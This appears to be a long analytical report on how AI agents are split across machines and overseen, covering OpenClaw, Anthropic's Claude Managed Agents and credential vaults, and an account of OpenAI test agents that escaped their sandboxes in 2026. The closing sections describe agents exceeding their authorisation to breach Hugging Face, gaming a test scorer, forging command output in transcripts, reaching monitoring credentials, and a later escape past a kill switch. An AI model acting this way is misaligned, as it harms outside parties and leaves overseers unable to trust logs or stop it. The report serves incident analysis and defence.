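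One owner reported having "launched this [OpenClaw] on LightSail to avoid it having access to my files". Lightsail is Amazon's service for renting small servers. This is sensible containment, because a command on the rented server cannot open a document on a laptop at home. But it doesn't protect anything the owner gives the agent access to. If the owner connects the agent to Gmail, it can still read the email, and the login is now on a rented machine. The prompts still go to the model provider, and the memory and session logs move to Amazon's server, so almost nothing of the agent remains on the owner's own computer.

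The study can show that such choices occur but not how common they are. It covers only what people chose to report on Reddit, and it counts posts rather than people, so someone who posts often is counted many times. The researchers checked the model's labels on 400 posts that they had also used to develop the labelling scheme. The human coders could see the model's labels while checking. Accuracy was at least 90%, but a measure that gives rare categories equal weight was as low as 0.60. One researcher read 240 excerpts closely to identify themes.

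### What the owner sees and what the provider sees

Oversight of an OpenClaw agent is split between the computer's owner and the model provider. The owner can read the session log, watch files change and shut down the Gateway. The provider sees only the prompts and the model's replies, and it can refuse to serve those replies. A skill's script could delete a folder and report success, and neither party would necessarily notice at the time.

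Owners who can see an agent's actions may still not have time to watch them. In the Reddit study, posts about the work of supervising the agent described a satisfied value 29.4% of the time, compared with 67.7% for posts about whether it got the task done. Some owners set a simple rule in advance, such as requiring a person to approve anything the agent sends, and had little trouble with it. Requests for approval that arrived in the middle of a task caused more trouble. One owner ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open elsewhere to authorise each step.

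The provider's side can be just as hard for the owner to see. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an apology from Anthropic for launching its model Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards that were invisible to users. Anthropic had hidden them because hidden safeguards are harder to probe and could be narrower. It then decided to send flagged requests visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to give developers a reason for each refusal. Until then, an owner reading a complete session log might not have known that a safeguard had affected the reply.

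### Replacing the model under a running agent

The provider's strongest power over an OpenClaw agent is to cut off its access to the model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended its two newest models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the suspension covered all users because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

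Access returned on July 1, though Mythos 5 came back only for selected US organisations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

At least some agents that depended on Fable 5 kept running while it was suspended. Cosmic, a company whose customers run agents on its platform, disabled the model and moved every agent that used it to Opus 4.8. Cosmic reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that its customers' agents had no downtime. After the suspension ended, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless a customer switched them back. This is a vendor's account of its own service, but it is technically unsurprising, because Opus 4.8 was still available and the scaffold only had to change the model name in its requests.

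OpenClaw can make the same change without anyone's help. An owner can list backup models, and OpenClaw's *Model failover* sets out when the Gateway switches to the next one on the list. The triggers include an overloaded server, an unpaid bill and a "model not found" error, which is a common response to a request for a withdrawn model. In current versions, the switch lasts for one turn, after which the Gateway tries the original model again. Unlike Cosmic's agent, an OpenClaw agent set up this way would therefore return to a restored model by itself. If the owner has picked a specific model for a session, however, the Gateway reports the failure and does not substitute another.

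The replacement model receives the same instructions, memory and conversation, and it acts through the same credentials. The Wang study ran all four models on a single OpenClaw installation, and altered files raised the rate of harmful actions under every one. If someone has tampered with an agent's memory, withdrawing the model won't repair it, and the next model will start from the same false information. The new model may also be easier to mislead. In the study, Opus 4.6 was the most resistant to altered memory and Sonnet 4.5 the least, so an agent that fell back from Opus to Sonnet would have become more vulnerable without any change to its files.

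The backup can also be a local model. One sample configuration in OpenClaw's documentation uses a hosted Claude model and names a model on the owner's computer as its first backup. This is a reasonable way to keep the agent running through an outage, but it would also keep the agent running if the provider withdrew the Claude model because it was dangerous. The agent would then be using a model that has no provider-side filters and that no company can switch off. The withdrawal would still remove the more capable model, which may matter most when the concern is a skill such as finding software flaws. An owner who wants a withdrawal to stop the agent can leave the list of backups empty.

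## Claude Managed Agents: reasoning and action on separate machines

An ordinary OpenClaw installation keeps the loop, the commands and the passwords on one computer. Anthropic started with a similar arrangement when it built Claude Managed Agents, a cloud service that runs long tasks for other companies. A customer chooses a model and supplies instructions, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs the loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how Notion users can assign work to Claude from a task board. Anthropic later put reasoning and action on separate machines, partly for security but also because the original arrangement was unreliable and slow.

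### One container for everything

In the first version, the scaffold, the session log and the sandbox shared a single container. This let the scaffold edit files directly and spared the engineers from designing connections between services. But if the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic compares such a machine to a pet that its owner has to nurse back to health, as opposed to cattle, which a farmer can replace.

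Engineers could watch a stream of events coming out of the container, but a bug in the scaffold, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To find out which had happened, an engineer had to open a command shell inside the container, which often also held the customer's data. Anthropic says this essentially left it unable to debug.

The scaffold was also designed on the assumption that everything Claude worked on was in the same container. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside a private cloud network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the scaffold themselves.

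The security problem was that code written by Claude ran in the same environment as the credentials. An attacker whose hidden instructions reached the model only had to get it to read its own environment variables, which are settings available to a program and often include access keys. With those keys, the attacker could start new sessions without any of the original session's restrictions.

### What happens after the split

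The current design separates the scaffold from the sandbox and keeps the log outside both. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find out why last night's software build failed.

1. The customer's application creates a session and sends the request, which goes into the log. The scaffold can add events to the log but does not rewrite old ones.

2. A scaffold process reads the log, builds a prompt and calls Claude. It doesn't wait for a sandbox to be ready.

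3. Claude returns a tool call to run the build again. The scaffold passes the command to a sandbox, starting one from a standard recipe if necessary. It treats the sandbox like any other tool: a name and an input go in, and text comes out.

4. The scaffold records the result in the log and calls Claude again.

5. If the sandbox dies, the scaffold reports this to Claude as a failed tool call. Claude can try again, and the scaffold then starts a new sandbox from the same recipe.

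6. If the scaffold dies, another scaffold process starts, fetches the log using the session's identifier and continues from the last event.

Recovery doesn't undo what the sandbox did before it failed. If it had already sent an email, a retry might send it again.

The log also contains more than the model sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to summarise or drop earlier material. The log keeps the original, and the scaffold can fetch parts of it, such as the events just before a particular action. Someone investigating a mistake should therefore check what the scaffold sent to the model.

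Being able to replace the scaffold also helps when models change, because a scaffold contains guesses about what a model can't do, and those guesses go out of date. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its text limit, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the resets became useless.

The split also shortened the time to first token, which is the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of a response. In the old design, every session had to start a container, copy the code repository into it and boot the process before the model could begin, even if the agent never ran a command. After the change, the median wait fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. The larger drop at the slow end makes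 sense if container setup was causing the longest delays. These figures come from Anthropic's own testing, and it gives no times in seconds.

This supports Shlegeris's prediction that developers would separate the parts of an agent for efficiency, whether or not they were cautious. It also means that a split is weak evidence of security, because a company could get most of the speedup while leaving a password in the sandbox.

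### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

To protect against stolen credentials, Anthropic decided to keep tokens where the agent's code can't reach them. The more obvious protection is to give the agent tokens that can do very little, but Anthropic considers this insufficient because whoever sets the limits has to guess what a model could do with a weak token, and models keep getting more capable.

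The service uses a code repository's access token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, and sets up the connection so that the agent can later upload and download code without handling the token. For outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic stores the customer's credentials in a vault. If Claude asks to post a message in Slack, the request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls Slack, so neither the sandbox nor the scaffold receives the credential.

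Command-line programs are harder to protect because they read their keys from the machine where they run. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a way around this that Anthropic added in June. The sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the key, and the program puts the placeholder in its request. At the edge of the network, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the destination is on the customer's approved list. If an injected instruction caused the key to be sent to an attacker's server, the attacker would receive only a useless placeholder.

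OpenAI similarly uses placeholders and a network proxy for the sandboxes it hosts. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes tokens that open only the storage folders or skills a customer has listed, which is closer to the approach Anthropic thought too weak on its own.

The security firm Pluto Security examined Managed Agents from inside a sandbox in April 2026. The firm's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* calls the vault the platform's strongest security property, but the vault protects only what customers put in it. The agent can still read a key pasted into its instructions, a file or an ordinary environment variable.

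Pluto Security also points out that an attacker who can't steal a token may still misuse the tools it unlocks. This seriously limits the protection a vault offers. An agent with permission to issue refunds, like the one in the Wang study, can issue an unwanted one without revealing a password, so a vault that prevents key theft wouldn't have stopped the refund.

Misuse of a credential through an agent's session is easier to deal with than theft of the credential. A stolen credential works from anywhere until someone cancels it, and the victim may have no record of how the thief uses it. Misuse through the agent requires a running session, and the calls appear in the log. If the customer removes the credential from the vault, running sessions lose access to it without a restart.

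The vault has its own weak points. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach any of its vaults to a new session. Each password a company adds to a vault therefore increases what an attacker could do with a stolen API key. When several agents share a session, the vault's credentials are available to all of them. Anthropic also warns that if a customer doesn't restrict which sites may receive a credential, the sandbox's general network policy is the only limit on where it can be sent.

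When Pluto Security tested the service, that network policy was unrestricted by default. Agents set up from the quickstart instructions could use every built-in tool without approval and connect to the whole internet. Only MCP tools, which are external, needed a person's approval by default. As with OpenClaw, the product had strong controls, but customers had to turn them on.

### When the customer runs the sandbox

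Since May 2026, customers have been able to run the sandbox themselves while Anthropic keeps running the loop. The customer installs a worker program, which resembles OpenAI's executor and makes only outbound connections, so the customer's firewall doesn't have to allow inbound ones. Anthropic places each new session in a queue. The worker claims the session, downloads the agent's skills and memory, runs each tool call locally, and posts the result back to Anthropic, where the model chooses the next action. An optional MCP tunnel lets Anthropic reach services inside the customer's private network, also through an outbound connection.

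If an agent opens a payroll file in such a sandbox to check for errors, the file stays on the customer's disk, but the worker sends its text to Anthropic as the result of the tool call. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that the service stores the session's history until the customer deletes it. Because of this storage, customers can't use the hosted service under a zero data retention agreement, in which Anthropic agrees not to keep the content of requests.

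Anthropic's documentation says that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic when a customer uses self-hosted sandboxes. The customer would have to add any step that removes salaries or names from them. Other descriptions of the product can give a different impression. Anthropic's launch announcement says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. Red Hat, a software company that tested the feature, goes further and says that only "sanitized results" go back to Anthropic.

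Each side can see and stop different things.

| | Anthropic, which runs the loop and the model | The customer, which runs the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Prompts, tool calls, returned results and stored memory | Files, processes and network traffic in the sandbox, and the session's history |
| Can block | Requests to the model, and tool calls that the agent's settings forbid | Network destinations, access to files, and system permissions |
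| Can stop | The loop and the model's output | The session, the worker, and any process in the sandbox |
| Has no direct control over | Processes already running in the sandbox, and copies of session data there | The servers that run the loop and the model |

Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for most of the sandbox's protection, including its outgoing traffic, isolation and logs. Anthropic does not inspect the software in the sandbox and can't know whether someone has stolen the worker's key. The key lets its holder collect jobs from the queue and submit results, so a thief could presumably read the jobs and feed false results to the model. The customer can revoke the key, which takes effect the next time the worker contacts Anthropic.

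If a customer attaches a memory store as read-only, the agent cannot change Anthropic's copy. Commands in the sandbox can still change the local copy, however, and later tool calls in that session may read the altered version. This is a smaller version of the memory tampering in the Wang study. The tampering normally lasts only one session, though the worker can leave its local copy behind if it shuts down abnormally.

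On November 12, Anthropic went further and announced a private beta in which customers run the scaffold, the sandboxes, the credential store and the log (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). The model still runs at Anthropic or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, the consultant Vonk (2026) observes that a list of approved websites limits where the agent can go but not what the model receives.

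Vonk, who read the documentation but didn't test the product, also found some less obvious connections. When the customer uses Anthropic's own endpoint, each model call carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and the customer can't turn these off. By default, another Claude model may answer a request that a safety filter declines. The customer isn't notified of the switch, but can find it in the session log or disable the feature.

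This version moves much of the oversight to the customer. Anthropic can no longer stop the loop, read the complete log, or repair a flaw in the scaffold by updating its own servers. If the customer reaches Claude through another cloud provider, the customer's server doesn't connect to Anthropic at all. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. If so, a fix that Anthropic could once have made itself now depends on the customer responding in time.

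### A program written in the cloud and run on the device

In all these versions, a remote model reads the results of each step before choosing the next, so private data keeps leaving even when the customer owns the sandbox. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) studies a different division of work, in which the remote model writes a whole program in advance and the user's device runs it.

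A program written in advance fails if it has to interpret something unexpected, so the researchers let it query a small language model on the device. In one of their examples, a user wants to repay Kristin for groceries, and the amount is in the user's text messages. The cloud model writes a 17-step program to find Kristin's contact details, fetch the messages, send the money and text her a confirmation. Sixteen of the steps are ordinary code. In the other, the program sends the messages to the small model with a question about how much the user owes, and requires a number in reply. The cloud model never receives the messages.

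If the program crashes, the device sends the error report to the cloud model, which writes a new version. The device gives up after five attempts.

The researchers tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands in simulated apps, such as those for messages, payments and files. They compared three arrangements: a program with no local model, a program that could consult a local model with 9 billion parameters, and the usual loop in which the cloud model reads everything. They repeated the comparison with three cloud models, on an easier and a harder set of tasks.

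| Tasks and cloud model | Program alone | Program with local model | Cloud-run loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Qwen-coder | 33.3% | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| Normal, Qwen-122B | 42.3% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| Normal, Qwen-27B | 45.8% | 60.7% | 81.0% |
| Challenge, Qwen-coder | 13.4% | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| Challenge, Qwen-122B | 25.7% | 28.8% | 38.6% |
| Challenge, Qwen-27B | 36.2% | 41.5% | 59.2% |

The local model raised scores in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points. Radovič and colleagues say this recovers a substantial part of the gap to the cloud-run loop. That is true for Qwen-122B on the normal tasks, where the local model closed about two thirds of the gap. On the challenge tasks it never closed more than a quarter. A small part of the gain came from the longer instructions the cloud model received, since scores rose slightly even on tasks that never used the local model.

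The local model can be very small. With Qwen-27B writing the programs, a 2-billion-parameter model on the device did as well as the 9-billion one, reaching 61.3% on the normal tasks. When small models ran the entire loop themselves, none with fewer than 5 billion parameters got above 5.9%, apparently because planning an errand is much harder than answering one question about a short piece of text.

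The privacy gain is large but incomplete. The researchers assume that the user's request contains nothing private, but the request in their own example tells the cloud that Kristin paid for the user's groceries. Error reports can also carry personal material. On the challenge tasks, 12 of 2,917 errors (0.4%) contained messages, notes or file contents. The share of tasks affected could be higher, since one task can produce several errors. The researchers plan to have the local model clean the reports before they go to the cloud.

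This division probably limits prompt injection too, though the study didn't test any attacks. A hostile text message might make the small model return the wrong amount, but it couldn't directly add a step to an existing program. Radovič and colleagues note that CaMeL, an earlier system with a similar structure, was designed specifically to prevent such attacks. The error reports are again a possible route for an attack, because the cloud model reads them before it writes the next version of the program.

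This privacy also reduces the provider's oversight, because the provider receives only the request and perhaps an error and can't follow what the program does. The user could read the program before running it, but few people would. A program may also have real effects before it crashes. The researchers found that leftovers from earlier attempts lowered success rates by at most 1.8 points. That is a small drop on a benchmark, but in real use a leftover effect could mean that the user pays Kristin twice.

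In this early experiment, the researchers ran the "cloud" models on their own graphics cards, used open models much weaker than the best commercial ones, and did not measure speed or battery use on a phone. For now, a user who wants the highest success rate has to let the remote model read the data.

### Whether separation makes an agent safer

Separation clearly improves protection against an attacker who takes over the sandbox, because the credentials in the vault and the session log are out of reach. In a local Claude Code session, an unsandboxed command could alter the log, but in Managed Agents the attacker would have to break into a different machine to hide what happened. Customers can permanently delete sessions, though, so a company that wants reliable evidence has to restrict who can do that.

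A damaged sandbox is also easy to replace, but doing so won't remove a false instruction from the agent's stored memory, just as replacing OpenClaw's model wouldn't.

The old container had few internal boundaries, but the split also creates new connections to protect. A customer who runs the sandbox now has a queue, a worker key, secrets for individual sessions, a vault and possibly a tunnel, and a mistake with any of them can expose something. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, notes that customers who host the sandbox are also responsible for enforcing its list of approved sites in their own firewall. For an agent that repairs builds, the list might contain only the code host and the package registry. If the customer never sets it up, Anthropic's side of the system won't do so.

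A more fundamental objection is that one scaffold can now reach many environments. Anthropic presents this as an advantage. Its earlier models weren't capable enough to work across several environments, but newer ones are, and agents can pass environments to one another. Suppose one agent can use a sandbox that browses the public web and another that contains payroll records. The two sandboxes aren't directly connected, and each may be secure. But if the agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page, that text enters the model's context, and the next tool call may go to the payroll sandbox. A firewall around either sandbox won't block this, because the model connects them.

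Separating reasoning from action can also make an agent harder to stop. In the single-container design, killing the container ended the session. The service is now built to survive the loss of any one part, so if an engineer kills a scaffold process, another may read the log and continue the session. To stop the agent, the customer has to interrupt the session itself and then check the sandbox for anything still running.

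The case for keeping credentials and logs away from code that a model wrote seems strong, because otherwise a single bad command could reach them. The safety case for letting one agent use many environments is much weaker. A customer can keep credentials and logs separate without giving one agent many environments, by assigning the web browsing and the payroll work to separate agents with separate vaults. Anthropic similarly recommends that customers who run untrusted code use a separate workspace and environment for each group of users or systems that shouldn't trust one another.

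## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI hadn't asked for any of this and didn't find out for nine days.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report on the whole incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

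The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and must use it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of the 898 tasks appear to be impossible. There are 198 that no model tested by OpenAI has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

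Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts and would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

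About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was available to the public.

### The machines involved

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each ran its commands in its own container, inside a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer). These sandboxes had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI could observe the agents through the transcripts it kept of their reasoning, commands and results, and through security tools that monitored the network for unusual activity.

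The weak point was an internal server that the sandboxes shared. OpenAI used this server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory, to download software packages from the internet and pass them to the sandboxes, where programs needed them to run. The agents found that they could leave notes on the server for one another, and they later exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

The main message board on this server began late on July 8. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Any agent that found the board could read it, and so could OpenAI, which ran the server. But when the company dealt with an earlier break-in there at the start of July, the leaders of its incident response did not realise what the notes were or why they mattered.

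On July 9 the agents gained full control of a container on a machine that had nothing to do with OpenAI. Modal, a cloud company, was hosting the container for a customer whose public application didn't require a login. Control of the container gave the agents much freer internet access, but they never broke out of it into Modal's wider platform. Modal and its customer could in principle have seen this activity, but OpenAI doesn't report that either noticed it at the time.

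The last group of machines was Hugging Face's production servers, which run its public service. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. They also gained full control of at least one underlying machine, collected passwords and keys, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could see its own servers, but much of what it later learned came from elsewhere. Its staff recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to the company's technical timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

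By the night of July 12, the agents had used stolen credentials to connect the container at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. The container belonged to a Modal customer and ran on Modal's platform, but OpenAI's models controlled it and it had access to Hugging Face's internal code. Who owned the container was therefore a poor guide to where the agents were acting.

### Where the models ran

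OpenAI describes its sandboxes and package server in detail but doesn't say where inference ran. It doesn't report that any weights moved during the incident or explicitly rule it out. The outside investigators can't settle the question, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise.

The rest of OpenAI's account is consistent with the weights staying on servers it controlled. The account describes commands and a small control program running at Hugging Face, not a model. OpenAI could also stop inference itself when it decided to in late July. Hugging Face's situation resembled the one in the laptop argument, because an agent had full control of a machine while its weights were somewhere else.

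The laptop argument is less reassuring for OpenAI, because these sandboxes were inside its own research environment. On July 19, in activity separate from the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's cloud clusters. They also read 956 entries from a store of passwords and keys. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these would have helped them reach model weights.

OpenAI later moved the research model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations, and began changing the associated keys. A careful company might do this after any serious break-in, so it is not evidence that weights had leaked.

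### Who could stop the agents

Hugging Face acted first, closing the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials. It also asked Modal to lock the agents out of the customer's container. The last action in its timeline came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

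An accident may have helped end the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including its most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, since they don't seem to have run out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was presumably not an attempt to stop it. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

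The companies then took a week to connect what each of them knew.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Discloses the break-in | |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | | Receives a security alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Links its agents to the attack, blocks ExploitGym and cuts the sandboxes' outbound access |
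| July 21 | | Discloses its role publicly |
| July 23 | | Reports that all work using the research model's family has stopped, and locks the weights |
| July 25 | | Stops all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how little a victim can tell about the model behind an attack. The company knew that an automated system had attacked it, but not whether the system used a hosted model or one with published weights. The difference mattered because if criminals had been running an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company could have switched it off.

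OpenAI had that power but didn't know it needed to use it. Willison used a talk that OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct how the company found out. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

Each company could stop only part of what was running. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its systems, but it couldn't end their runs. Some of the agents it locked out noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited for access to return. OpenAI could end the runs, stop inference and lock the weights, but none of this would have removed the control program from Hugging Face's workers.

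Even OpenAI took time to shut down its own models. It locked the weights on July 23 but didn't stop the last of the related inference until July 25, and it doesn't explain the gap. A company also has to know where every copy of a model is before it can stop them all. On July 29, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still in light use and shut that down too.

### What the alerts, logs and written reasoning showed

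On June 27, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A second alert came on July 5, after the agents crashed the package server with too much traffic. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, brought up a rebuilt one and let the tests resume on July 7. The third alert, on July 19, concerned unusual requests involving the server's access rights.

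OpenAI's report lists no alert from the days when agents were inside Hugging Face. The alerts OpenAI did receive showed which machine was behaving strangely but little about what the agents were trying to do. Staff who saw a scan or a crashed server could reasonably treat it as a local fault, especially during a hacking test.

Hugging Face's monitoring worked better during the attack. A language model sorted the company's security signals, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider.

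Logged tool calls show much more than network alerts because they include each command and its output. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At least 96 of these, roughly 7%, misstated some of what the agent had done. The agents had tampered with the sandbox-side software that runs commands, so a transcript could show a different command from the one that ran, or output that the command never produced.

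Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, and their written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases, which would by design be harder to find. The 7% is best treated as a minimum for this group of agents, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary agents do this.

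OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false output. The two accounts may be about different records. OpenAI may also mean that the log correctly stored what the sandbox returned, even if that output was false. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

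On either reading, a scaffold's record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scaffold's only information about what a command did is what the sandbox returns. A separate log like the one in Claude Managed Agents protects old entries, but a compromised sandbox can still supply false new ones. An overseer needs to compare the scaffold's record with a second one that the agent can't reach, such as a record of network traffic measured outside the sandbox. Even security sensors may be within an agent's reach, since the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

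The transcripts also had gaps because containers sometimes reset. The investigators estimate that these resets erased records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

The model's written reasoning was the most revealing record. The model produces this text during inference, so tampering with how a sandbox runs commands doesn't change it. The agents also wrote frankly about what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried.

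Agents' reasoning can also correct a mistaken account of their motives. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed to want mainly information about the scorer, while about 30% seemed to want mainly solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

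At the time of the incident, OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' reasoning focused more on staff using the models to write code than on research runs like these. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and estimates that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 UTC on July 11, when a Hugging Face worker first returned internal data, the page would have come before the agents found a set of working Hugging Face credentials on July 10.

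This is OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight about a system it built. The outside investigators did not test it because their agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor produces, which affects how seriously tired staff would take a page at night. Even a page that staff take seriously only helps if they act on it. In June, an alert reached the right people, who correctly identified the message board but let the run continue.

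### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes. Risky or untrusted code from a model now has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which is generally harder to escape than a container because it doesn't share the host's operating system. The sandbox and the wider cluster have separate network controls, so an agent that gets past the first should still face the second. OpenAI also added controls meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

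OpenAI also set rules for its staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the run in June.

Some of the new monitoring happens where the model runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect the model's activity at every token it generates and send worrying cases to automated investigators. An agent with full control of its sandbox would have no obvious way to falsify the activity they inspect.

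Despite these measures, on September 20 an agent in a training sandbox reached a public chatbot on the internet through a gap in the network filtering. OpenAI paused training again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

Detection was far quicker this time. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. But the run ended only after about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

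OpenAI then moved frontier training into an environment with no internet connection and set its strongest models to attack the new defences, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained in October. The models still found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. These results are a reason not to rely on virtual machines alone for containment.

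In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central halt for research jobs. The halt stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

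The 35-second limit starts when someone gives the order. On July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents read the stored secrets and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. A faster switch would have saved little time unless someone had decided to use it sooner. The automatic stop may therefore be more valuable than the 35-second limit, at least for escapes that monitoring detects. Neither measure undoes commands that have already taken effect on another company's servers.

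### Whether this was an ordinary sandbox failure

Some security specialists saw little new in the attack. The security software company Elastic called the path "familiar". Untrusted data led to code running on a server, and the intruder collected credentials and used them to get into other machines. Elastic says its existing detection rules cover such behaviour, though it has an interest in saying so. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) also urged people to keep the event in perspective.

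This view has a lot of merit. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same credential for the package server, and it gave internet access to a machine that untrusted code could reach. Security engineers have warned against both practices for years. OpenAI's staff had also seen the message board before the attack and decided that the test could continue. Better separation of machines, or a more cautious decision on June 27, might well have prevented the incident.

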